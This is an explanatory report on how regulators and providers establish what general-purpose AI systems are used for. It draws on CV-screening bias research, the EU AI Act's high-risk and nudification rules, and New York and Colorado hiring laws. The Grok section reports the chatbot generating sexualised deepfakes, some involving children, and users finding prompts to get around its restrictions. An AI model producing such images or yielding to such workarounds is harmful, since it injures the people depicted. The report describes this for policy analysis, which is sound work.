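# Determining what a general-purpose AI system is actually used for

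## What it means to say what an AI system is used for

A general-purpose AI system is an AI product that can serve many purposes. Familiar examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, but the term also covers models that software firms access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The design of older software, such as a payroll program, mostly determined its use, whereas a chatbot offers everyone the same empty text box, and its use depends on who is typing and why. Yet many laws, company policies and safety tests apply only to particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, so someone has to establish what the system is being used for.

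People can use a single AI product for a very wide range of tasks. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted about 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat, using the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 332 work activities. Although people use this product almost entirely for work, 169 of the activities appeared often enough for the researchers to count them.

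The company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market is its provider. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in its own activity, and the end user is whoever types into it. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines provider and deployer in roughly these terms, but excludes people whose use is personal and non-professional from the definition of deployer. One firm can hold two roles. If it builds and sells recruiting software based on another company's model, it becomes a provider too. Providers also write usage policies, which set rules for what people may do with their AI, and these can define roles differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats everyone who submits inputs as a "user", from a person on the free app to a business building on the API.

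### Forty CVs and a request

Suppose a recruiter pastes 40 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranked summary. The chatbot's maker is the provider, the recruiter's employer is the deployer and the recruiter is the end user. The applicants have none of these roles, though they have the most at stake. There are at least four true answers to the question of what the chatbot is used for here:

- **Wording of the request:** some pasted text, with an instruction to summarise and rank it.
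- **Task performed:** summarising documents and putting them in order.
- **Role in a decision:** screening job applicants.
- **End sought:** filling a vacancy or, possibly, keeping a certain group of people out of the firm.

Linguists have long had ways to describe the form of an utterance, but form reveals little about goals. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, point out that a linguistic scheme can label something a question without showing whether the person wants a fact, a summary or a piece of code. Their own scheme, developed from 1,193 public chatbot conversations, sorts what people ask for into 57 request types. In its terms, the recruiter's message combines "user-provided content" (the CVs), a "summarization request" and an "evaluative judgment", none of which concerns jobs. Shelby and colleagues deliberately classify the observable action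 because very different motives can lie behind the same action. For example, they put a request for a script to steal saved banking details in the same category as a request for a helpful script. Even so, the labels are not perfectly consistent, since the paper classifies one request for simple malware as functional content and a nearly identical one as creative content. Still, the conversation log contains all the evidence there is about wording.

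The log also shows the task, although what the user is trying to accomplish can differ from what the AI does to help. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) classified both for about 100,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024. In 40% of conversations, the two had no work activity in common. In the newer workplace data, Counts and colleagues found an average of 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.26 on the system's. In the CV exchange, "summarising" describes what the chatbot does, but the recruiter is doing something else, which a classifier has to infer from the text. A message that reads only "rank these by relevant experience" could also come from a careers adviser running a workshop or a researcher testing the chatbot for bias.

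A chat log doesn't show what role the system's output played in a decision. Two recruiters could have identical chats in which a chatbot summarizes and ranks 40 CVs. One reads all 40 anyway and uses the summary as a memory aid. The other interviews the top five and never opens the remaining files, so the chatbot's ranking has in effect eliminated 35 candidates.

Real recruiters vary along these lines, and they do not always describe their own practice accurately. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States, 14 of whom listed ChatGPT among the tools they used. One called the in-house AI tool that did her initial screening "basically like a filter" and said she didn't need to double-check whom it filtered out. Another asked ChatGPT what percentage of the job description each CV matched and treated the answer as "a helpful tip". A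 director of recruitment said his team made no real hiring decisions with AI, though AI drafted the team's interview questions and scoring rubrics.

Twenty-two people recalling their own habits cannot show how common this is, and the claim that the AI steered the outcomes is the researchers' interpretation. An experiment supports it, though. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs alongside simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. According to the trade publication HR Dive, participants who had no AI or a neutral one chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. Those with a moderately biased AI tended to favor the group it favored, and those with a severely biased AI made choices only slightly less biased than its recommendations. The participants were not HR professionals, as Surati and colleagues note, so the size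 of the effect in a real recruiting office is uncertain. Still, a human making the final choice does not guarantee that the AI's part was small.

The user's purpose is even harder to see. The recruiter probably just wants to fill a job. But if she wanted to keep out older applicants, she could ask the chatbot to favour recent graduates, and a recruiter filling a trainee post might ask for the same thing. This is a dual-use request, meaning that its wording fits both a legitimate and a harmful purpose.

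People sometimes volunteer helpful context in a chat ("I'm hiring a bookkeeper and need five to interview"), but this is still testimony, and the interviews with recruiters suggest that even honest testimony about AI's role can be wrong. As a provider, Anthropic (2025) faced the same limit. Its tool for analysing usage covered only conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and could not follow what people did with the outputs, so the company interviewed 1,250 professionals. Of those from the general workforce, 65% described AI's main role as working with them on tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. In the logs, 47% of tasks were collaborative. Anthropic offers several explanations for the gap, including that the two samples differed and that people may rework outputs after the chat ends, so neither figure can simply be used to correct the other.

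### Function, purpose, misuse and capability

Functional use is the part an AI system plays in someone's activity or decision, whatever the product or request is called. For the recruiter who interviews only the top five, the functional use is applicant screening. Three related ideas are easy to confuse with functional use.

In EU law, an AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as shown in its instructions, marketing, statements and technical documents. If the chatbot's maker sells it as an assistant for writing and analysis, that is its intended purpose, whether or not the recruiter uses it that way.

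Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour, even without malice. If the instructions rule out hiring decisions, a busy recruiter who pastes in 40 CVs anyway is misusing the product in this sense, because the provider could have expected someone to do so.

Capability is what the model is able to do. The chatbot could rank CVs before anyone asked it to, and it still can while the recruiter is asking it about train times. Some rules have a capability-based trigger, meaning they apply because of what a model can do, or because of a proxy such as the amount of computing used to train it, regardless of what people use it for. Most of the rules that affect the recruiter are not triggered by capability.

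### What depends on the answer

Use-based regulation sets duties according to what a system is used for. A high-risk use is one that a law or company policy subjects to extra duties because it affects people's health, rights, livelihood or safety. Hiring is a standard example. Anthropic's policy lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" among its high-risk areas. Anyone who uses its models to produce a recommendation of this kind must tell the applicant that AI played a part, and must have a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation review it before it takes effect. The policy exempts internal summarisation and analysis that is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered".

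A ranked summary of 40 CVs could fall on either side of that line, since the word "ranking" seems to bring it in and "summarization" seems to leave it out. The sensible test is the summary's role in the decision, meaning whether the ranking determined who advanced or served as notes for someone who read every file. The purpose also matters, because the policy bans discriminatory practices even when a human reviews the results. The company's rules therefore depend on role and purpose, the two levels that can't be settled from the log.

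A policy change can also alter which rules apply to the same conversation. In an earlier policy update, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, which seems to have excluded a recruiter's in-house ranking. The current version has no such limit. ConductAtlas, a third-party policy tracker, dates that version to 12 November 2026.

European regulators are making a similar distinction. *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, gives the example of tools whose scores and rankings are the "primary input" to recruitment decisions. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can still be high-risk when a human formally makes the decision, if its output heavily influences who advances.

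Testers also choose evaluations, the tests that measure how well or how safely a model performs, to match what the system is used for. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested the two halves of the recruiter's request separately. For summarising, they changed the demographic signals in a CV, such as the name, and checked whether the summary's tone, readability and similar features shifted. Up to 20% of their statistical comparisons between racial groups showed a meaningful difference, against 3% for gender. For ranking, they counted how many of the top five CVs for a job fell out of the top five after a change of name. On average, nearly half fell out, and across shortlists of different lengths, changes of gender had about as much effect as changes of race. A tester who had classified the use as summarising would have concluded that gender hardly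 mattered.

The comparison has weaknesses. The ranking tests used embedding models, which score how similar two texts are, while chat-style models wrote the summaries, so part of the gap may come from the type of model. Trivial edits such as typos could also change the rankings, sometimes as much as changing the name did, which suggests that the rankings are fragile in general as well as biased. The models also date from 2024, so the method carries over to current systems but the results may not.

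Testers can find some flaws only once they know that the system is choosing between people. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models screening CVs preferred those they had written themselves to those written by humans or other models, even when the content was of equal quality. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Someone testing a model's summaries would have no reason to look for this preference.

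### Sorting conversations by machine

A large provider handles too many conversations for staff to read, and privacy commitments often forbid reading them. Providers therefore rely on usage classifiers, which are models that assign conversations or requests to categories of use, much as a spam filter sorts email. Four terms describe how far to trust a classifier, and an invented example shows how they are related.

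If 100 of 100,000 conversations really are applicant screening, the prevalence of that use is one in a thousand. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier catches, so at 90% sensitivity it finds 90 of the 100. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. At 99% specificity, it wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 conversations, which makes 999 false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. If applicant screening made up a tenth of all conversations, the same classifier would have a precision of about 91%. Low prevalence is normal for uses of a general-purpose system because it has so many uses. In the Microsoft workplace data, seeking information and refining text account for almost 60% of prompts, and many less common uses make up the rest.

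A classifier can also look more accurate than it is when most labels rarely apply. Tomlinson and colleagues compared their classifier's labels with human ones on 195 conversations and found overall agreement well above 90%. However, most of the 332 possible labels do not apply to any given conversation, so a labeller who answered "no" to nearly everything would still agree with a colleague most of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The classifier and the humans had a kappa of about 0.40. Two humans had a kappa of only about 0.51 with each other, which the researchers attributed to unclear boundaries between the activities.

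Sensitivity, specificity and precision can be calculated only if somebody knows the right answer. Careful readers of the log can supply one for the wording of a request and the task performed, though they will disagree about as much as those scores suggest. To learn whether the recruiter relied on the summary to decide who got an interview, they would have to find out which of the 40 CVs the recruiter opened.

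## How EU law reads purpose from presentation, outputs and safeguards

Regulators and chatbot makers are unlikely to find out whether a recruiter opened all 40 CVs, but the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, can mostly be applied without that information. Its rules on high-risk systems depend on what the provider wrote about the product before anyone used it. A newer part of the Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. This ban depends less on the provider's description and more on the system's output and safeguards.

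### Purpose on paper

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU product law requires an outside assessment, as with many medical devices. Or, under Article 6(2), its intended purpose may match one of the uses in Annex III, a closed list that covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and the courts. In employment, point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market.

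Comparing a system with the list requires knowing its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) bases on the provider's own materials. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave this assessment to the provider, supervised by market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules. Most entries in Annex III cover systems "intended to be used" for something, and the Commission treats that phrase as identical to intended purpose. The provider must classify the system before it reaches the market, so the classification does not require anyone to be using it yet. The system therefore has the same classification for both recruiters described earlier, the one who read every file and the one who never looked past the top five.

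A provider's duties depend heavily on whether hiring is part of the system's intended purpose or is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines separately. Article 9 requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse, but only as part of managing the risks of a high-risk system. If a chatbot isn't high-risk, Article 9 doesn't require its provider to plan for recruiters pasting in CVs, even if that use is predictable.

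### Products presented as good for anything

A provider's documents are a good enough guide to the intended purpose of a payroll program. But a chatbot's provider may write only that it helps with writing, analysis and everyday questions, which, read literally, includes no high-risk use. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit it or rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat its intended purpose as including those uses. The system would then be high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do. The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation.

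A provider can't exclude a use from a system's intended purpose just by forbidding it in the terms of service. If the terms forbid hiring decisions but a page for customers shows an HR team ranking applicants with the product, the overall presentation outweighs the exclusion. To keep hiring out of the intended purpose, the provider would have to describe the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials.

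The paragraph fits awkwardly with the distinction between purpose and misuse, because foreseeability is part of the definition of misuse but here helps to establish purpose. One can reconcile the two by looking first at how the provider presents the system. A foreseeable use is misuse if the provider has properly excluded it, and part of the purpose if the provider has left it open. But then a recruiter who does the same thing with two similar chatbots may be misusing one and not the other, depending on how carefully each provider worded its website.

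It also, oddly, puts providers that permit hiring uses on conditions, as Anthropic does, in a riskier position than competitors that simply forbid those uses in all their materials. Under paragraph 12, a conditional policy reads as an acknowledgement that hiring is among the product's uses, even though the conditions may protect applicants better than a prohibition nobody enforces.

The paragraph's list of materials does not include usage data. If a provider's own classifiers counted thousands of CV rankings a week, the provider would have good evidence of functional use, and an authority could perhaps cite those counts to show that the use was foreseeable. But if the provider had consistently excluded hiring uses, nothing in the paragraph would make the counts a reason to reclassify the system.

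### The rival reading, in which the user supplies the purpose

On another view, whoever puts a general-purpose tool to a particular use gives it that purpose. The maker of a spreadsheet doesn't intend every calculation people do with it. Article 3(12) refers to a "specific context and conditions of use", which a blank text box lacks. Article 25(1)(c) supports this view too. A deployer or other third party can take on a provider's obligations by modifying the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk. Lawmakers evidently expected some general-purpose systems to start outside the high-risk category.

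The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds some of this view in the drafts, which it reads as largely confirming that the burden falls on the entity that determines and directs the high-risk use. It adds that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against providers of broadly marketed systems, and that this may be hard to rebut because many of these providers advertise uses in HR, legal research and the public sector.

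The two readings differ on who has the provider's duties in the recruiter's case. Suppose the maker advertises its chatbot to every department, including HR, and its terms are the only place it forbids use for hiring decisions. Under paragraph 12, the chatbot is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. The maker has the provider's duties, and the recruiter's employer has the lighter duties of a deployer, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. If the user supplies the purpose, the employer has the provider's duties instead, and a firm of thirty people would have to document the design of a model whose internals it has never seen.

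If the maker has excluded hiring in all its materials and the recruiter pastes in the CVs anyway, the maker is not responsible on either reading, and Article 25(1)(c) is the only remaining basis for holding anyone responsible as a provider. It is unclear whether pasting CVs into a text box "modifies" the intended purpose, since the maker specifies that purpose and the recruiter has not changed the specification. But if only a rewritten manual or a rebranded product counted, the provision would not cover the easiest way to repurpose a chatbot, which is to type something into it. The case for applying it seems fairly clear when an employer instructs its staff to screen applicants this way, but less so when a lone recruiter acts against company policy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle this.

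Paragraph 12 is more convincing when a maker seeks HR customers, because the maker profits from the use and can test the model for the effects that Seshadri and colleagues found when they changed the names on CVs. It is less convincing when the maker said nothing about hiring, because the maker is then presumed to intend a use it never mentioned.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, also changed what the original maker must do for an employer that becomes the provider. Under the new Article 25(2), the maker has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the maker clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A maker that thoroughly excludes hiring can therefore avoid both the classification and the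 duty to help. The employer would then have a provider's obligations but no right under this article to the information it needs to meet them. That should deter careful employers from using such a chatbot for screening, but it does little to stop careless ones.

Supervision can also be split. Under the same regulation, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as is normal for the big chatbots. National authorities still supervise employers outside the provider's corporate group. If a recruiter at one of these employers used such a chatbot, the AI Office would examine what the provider wrote about hiring, and a national authority would be responsible for the employer.

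### Human review and divided workflows

A system that matches an entry in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3), if the provider can show that it poses no significant risk because it is intended only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
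- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A system that profiles people can't qualify for any of the exceptions. The Act borrows the term from EU data protection law, which defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by suitability almost certainly does this. One that only converts CVs into a uniform layout probably doesn't, and might qualify for the exception for narrow procedural tasks. The recruiter who requested a "ranked summary" was asking for both kinds of work.

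In the European Commission's view, human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose, even if a person makes the final decision, so it has no effect on whether the system matches Annex III. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so such oversight is a poor reason to treat a system as not high-risk. Human involvement can matter only as evidence that the system's tasks really are procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work, and a provider can't obtain an exemption just by requiring that somebody be involved.

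The law firm Freshfields sees material influence on decisions as the common thread in the drafts' examples. That influence depends on the system's role in a decision, which a chat log doesn't reveal. But the provider has to consider which tasks it intends the system to perform, so the role that counts is the planned one, which is easier to check. A ranking tool is therefore no less risky in law if a recruiter reads all 40 files, and a layout tool doesn't become a ranking tool if she ignores 35 of them, unless her employer has repurposed it in the sense of Article 25.

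A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before the product goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Regulation 2026/1744 reduced the information required for registration but kept both duties. Authorities can ask to see the documented assessment, which gives them a record of how the provider reasoned about purpose. They would not have this record for a chatbot whose maker concluded that Annex III never applied.

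Providers could also try to divide a high-risk task into harmless-looking pieces. In a recruitment workflow, for example, one component might copy qualifications and dates into a table, a second score each row, and a third write invitations to the top five. Taken alone, the first looks procedural. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, components whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual count as a single system, and an exemption for one module lapses if the whole configuration shapes key parts of the decision. The Commission also applies this to agentic systems, which coordinate and carry out linked actions. A component can still qualify for an exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the outputs that influence the case, such as a tool that books interview rooms after the recruiter has chosen the candidates.

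This rule works best when a provider has designed the workflow in advance. But a recruiter can now ask a general-purpose agent to find five people worth interviewing, and the agent may divide the job into extraction, scoring and correspondence while it runs. No product document describes that workflow. The authority must then ask again whether the provider presented the agent too broadly, under paragraph 12, or whether the employer repurposed it.

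The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the deadline for comments from 23 June 2026 to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December, and the European Commission's web guide to the test, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still refers to a draft. There is time to revise it because the EU postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

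### Grok and the ban on AI-made intimate images

The ban grew out of an episode in which a regulator would have learned very little from the product's description. In late December 2025 the social network X added picture editing to Grok, its general-purpose chatbot. Users then created and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls directly on the platform (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). By early January Grok was generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of which involved children, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission opened a formal investigation. X limited the feature to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing, but users still found prompts to get around the restrictions.

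*EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 20 January that the EU might add such a ban to the AI Act. Lawmakers adopted one on 8 July as part of Regulation 2026/1744. A rule based on intended purpose would easily have covered dedicated "nudification" apps, which exist to undress people in photographs, but a different rule was needed for a chatbot that most people use to edit holiday photos and some use to make nude images of classmates.

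Two new points in Article 5(1), the Act's list of prohibited practices, describe the material. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to its generation or manipulation. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, for example for police work or for testing whether a system complies with the ban. Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the regulation, excludes cartoonish bodies and partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts. "Sexualised" is a wider category, so some of the Grok images that Euronews counted may fall outside the ban.

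A new Article 5(1a) sets out who is liable, with one test for providers and another for deployers. A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market in either of two situations. In one, producing such material is the system's intended purpose, as with a nudification app. In the other, intention is irrelevant and three things have to be true together:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make such output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
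2. Users can get it without significant technical modification of the system.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Grok in January 2026 would probably have met the first two conditions. Ordinary users were getting thousands of images an hour from ordinary requests, which is hard to call unforeseeable or a fluke. The dispute would have been over the third condition and how many of the images were explicit enough to count.

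The ban requires safeguards to account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to get around them, whereas a provider can escape the rules for high-risk systems by successfully labelling a use as misuse. A sentence in X's terms forbidding users to undress people would have been a usage restriction, which recital 12 lists as one of many possible safeguards, but it would not have taken the images outside the ban.

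A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the prohibited material. According to recital 12, this includes bypassing a lawful system's safeguards to do so, but excludes accidental generation and lawful use of a badly protected system. For example, a photographer who retouches landscapes with an unfiltered chatbot does not break the ban, though the chatbot's provider may have broken it.

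### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The articles never define "reasonable and adequate" in the provider's test, though Recital 12 partly explains it. The recital lists possible measures, among them cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The European Union considers them adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output in each specific case. What is reasonable also depends on the system, including whether its provider releases it as open source and so has less control over it afterwards.

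This still leaves a provider unsure how effective its safeguards must be. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, whereas the recital accepts a sufficient reduction, and neither gives a number. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles. If safeguards stopped 99% of an output as large as Grok's, 67 images an hour would still get through, or about 1,600 a day. Authorities and courts would have to judge whether that is "sufficient". Another weakness is that adequacy is tied to the state of the art, so the standard depends partly on what other providers have managed to do. But a fixed figure written in 2026 might soon be too lax or, for some kinds of release, impossible to meet.

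The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore have to comply before the guidelines are final. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher figure for most companies but the lower one for small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification service with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000.

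Dedicated nudification apps are the easiest cases to judge, yet most stayed online after the ban began. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. That is too soon to judge the law, but doubt about what these sites are for can hardly be the obstacle. Gaps in national enforcement are part of the problem. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Commission has meanwhile asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find the apps, what they are doing to stop the apps spreading.

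### The purposes that still matter

An authority applying the ban to the provider of a general-purpose image tool like Grok's can send the system a set of prompts, see how often it returns prohibited material, and examine the safeguards. It doesn't need to read the provider's marketing or learn why any user made a request. This works because the harm is largely visible in the output, and it is much easier than establishing whether a recruiter relied on a ranking. A ranked list of applicants doesn't show what role it played in hiring, so a rule against foreseeable and reproducible CV rankings would cover nearly every capable chatbot without distinguishing the uses that matter.

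Even for images, the output alone doesn't always show whether it is lawful. Two identical nude pictures of the same woman can differ in legality because she agreed to one and not the other, and a filter can't detect consent from the pixels. A provider can refuse all realistic nude images of identifiable people, including some lawful ones, or try to verify consent. For systems intended to make such images, recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The provider also has to judge whether the person is real and identifiable, which may be impossible when a user uploads a stranger's photograph and describes it as a character from a novel.

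Medical uses raise a similar problem. The ban allows anatomical simulations with the patient's consent and, in exceptional cases, diagnosis and treatment when a patient can't consent, so the same request may be lawful from a hospital but unlawful from someone else. For deployers, the test is still purpose alone. If an explicit image of a colleague turns up in someone's account, the authority has to decide whether that person asked for it or got it by accident after an innocent request. The prompts will often show which. If the request was vague, or if several people shared the account, the authority will need evidence from outside the chat.

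## Product labels and actual function in hiring, health and companionship

Outside the EU, too, a company's duties can depend on how the provider or someone else describes a product. New York City lets employers judge whether their hiring software does enough to need an audit. US medical law relies heavily on manufacturers' claims to tell medical devices from wellness apps. In both fields, people have since tried to check what the tools do.

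### Hiring software that only "assists"

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, becoming the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software built on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in outcome by sex and race, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates, but the tool doesn't have to pass the audit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

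A vendor may call its product an assistant or a matching aid, but the name doesn't settle whether the law applies. That depends on how much weight the employer gives the output. Under a rule from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, an employer meets the test if it does any of the following:

- relies solely on a simplified output, such as a score or ranking;
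- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had reached.

The recruiter who looks only at the chatbot's top five seems to meet the first condition, while the one who reads all 40 CVs meets none, so only the first recruiter's employer would need an audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that an applicant could encounter one vendor's tool at two companies and be protected by an audit at only one, depending on how each company describes its internal process.

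An employer can also avoid the rule's second condition through its choice of weights. If an AI score counts for 32% and a written test and an interview count for 34% each, the condition is not met, even though the score will decide many close cases. While the rule was still a proposal, the research institute Data & Society argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the agency was defining the tools more narrowly than the city council had intended.

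Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 to find out how many employers thought the law covered them. The students looked for audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that had openings in New York City at the time.

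The researchers don't conclude that the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer may not have a hiring tool that the law covers, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" anyone. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law or exempt from it. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, which leaves out much of the job market.

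In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 firms that answered said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, since nobody examined their hiring. But some of the published material suggests that employers were reading the law too narrowly. One posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it believed the law didn't cover the tool. Others told applicants that they didn't rely solely on such software, but that doesn't exempt them, because the rule also covers software that counts for more than any other criterion.

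Employers have a reason to prefer the modest description. An audit that shows a racial gap is useful evidence for anyone suing over discrimination, and such a suit can cost far more than the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The published audits contain 386 impact ratios, which compare one group's selection rate with that of a better-performing group. Suspiciously few of them, only nine, fall below 0.8, the level at which US regulators conventionally start to suspect discrimination. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is hearsay from people with a financial interest in selling audits, but it is consistent with the published ratios.

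### Who checked the checkers

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, to complain about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

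The gap between one and 17 is embarrassing for the agency, but it concerns only employers that had already published audits. The agency took its 32 companies from lists of such firms made by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore measures how well the agency checked paperwork, not how many employers had wrongly decided that they needed none. A misleading label would do the most harm among those employers.

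Someone has to look for those employers to find them. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the agency no proactive investigatory powers, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the agency could act without a complaint but rarely did. The auditors suggested leads, such as federal discrimination cases that involve hiring software. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could reveal how recruiters use the tools' output. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations proactively or to study why complaints were so rare. In *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

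### Presuming that a ranking mattered

Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as hiring. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law offered two readings of "trivial" in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose between them. Under the stricter reading, only a factor with a trifling or incidental effect would be exempt. Under the looser one, a factor could be exempt if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. The looser reading is more favorable to a recruiter who reads all 40 files, but it stretches the meaning of "trivial", since a factor can fall well short of being the main one without being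 trivial. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, thought the choice would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools (*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, 2026).

Both drafts contained a presumption. If a tool produced a rank, score or recommendation about a person, the decision-maker saw it and the outcome agreed with it, the state would presume that it had influenced the decision. Under the stricter draft, an employer could rebut this in several ways, including by showing that the recruiter:

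- recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output;
- never viewed the output;
- decided against it;
- applied a documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average.

The state adopted final rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a hiring-industry newsletter, quotes them as presuming that a tool influenced a decision when the employer reviews its "rank, score, classification, recommendation" before or during that decision. An employer that disputes this needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to overrule the tool.

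New York's investigators would have to establish how a firm weighs its criteria before they could say the law applies, while Colorado's can start with evidence that a recruiter saw a ranking. The presumption also gives employers a motive to record information that a chat log lacks. Fisher Phillips was already advising clients in August to note when decision-makers form their views and what they read, though some of those notes will be perfunctory. The employer still first decides whether the law covers it, so an applicant whose rejection letter never mentions AI may not know there is anything to complain about.

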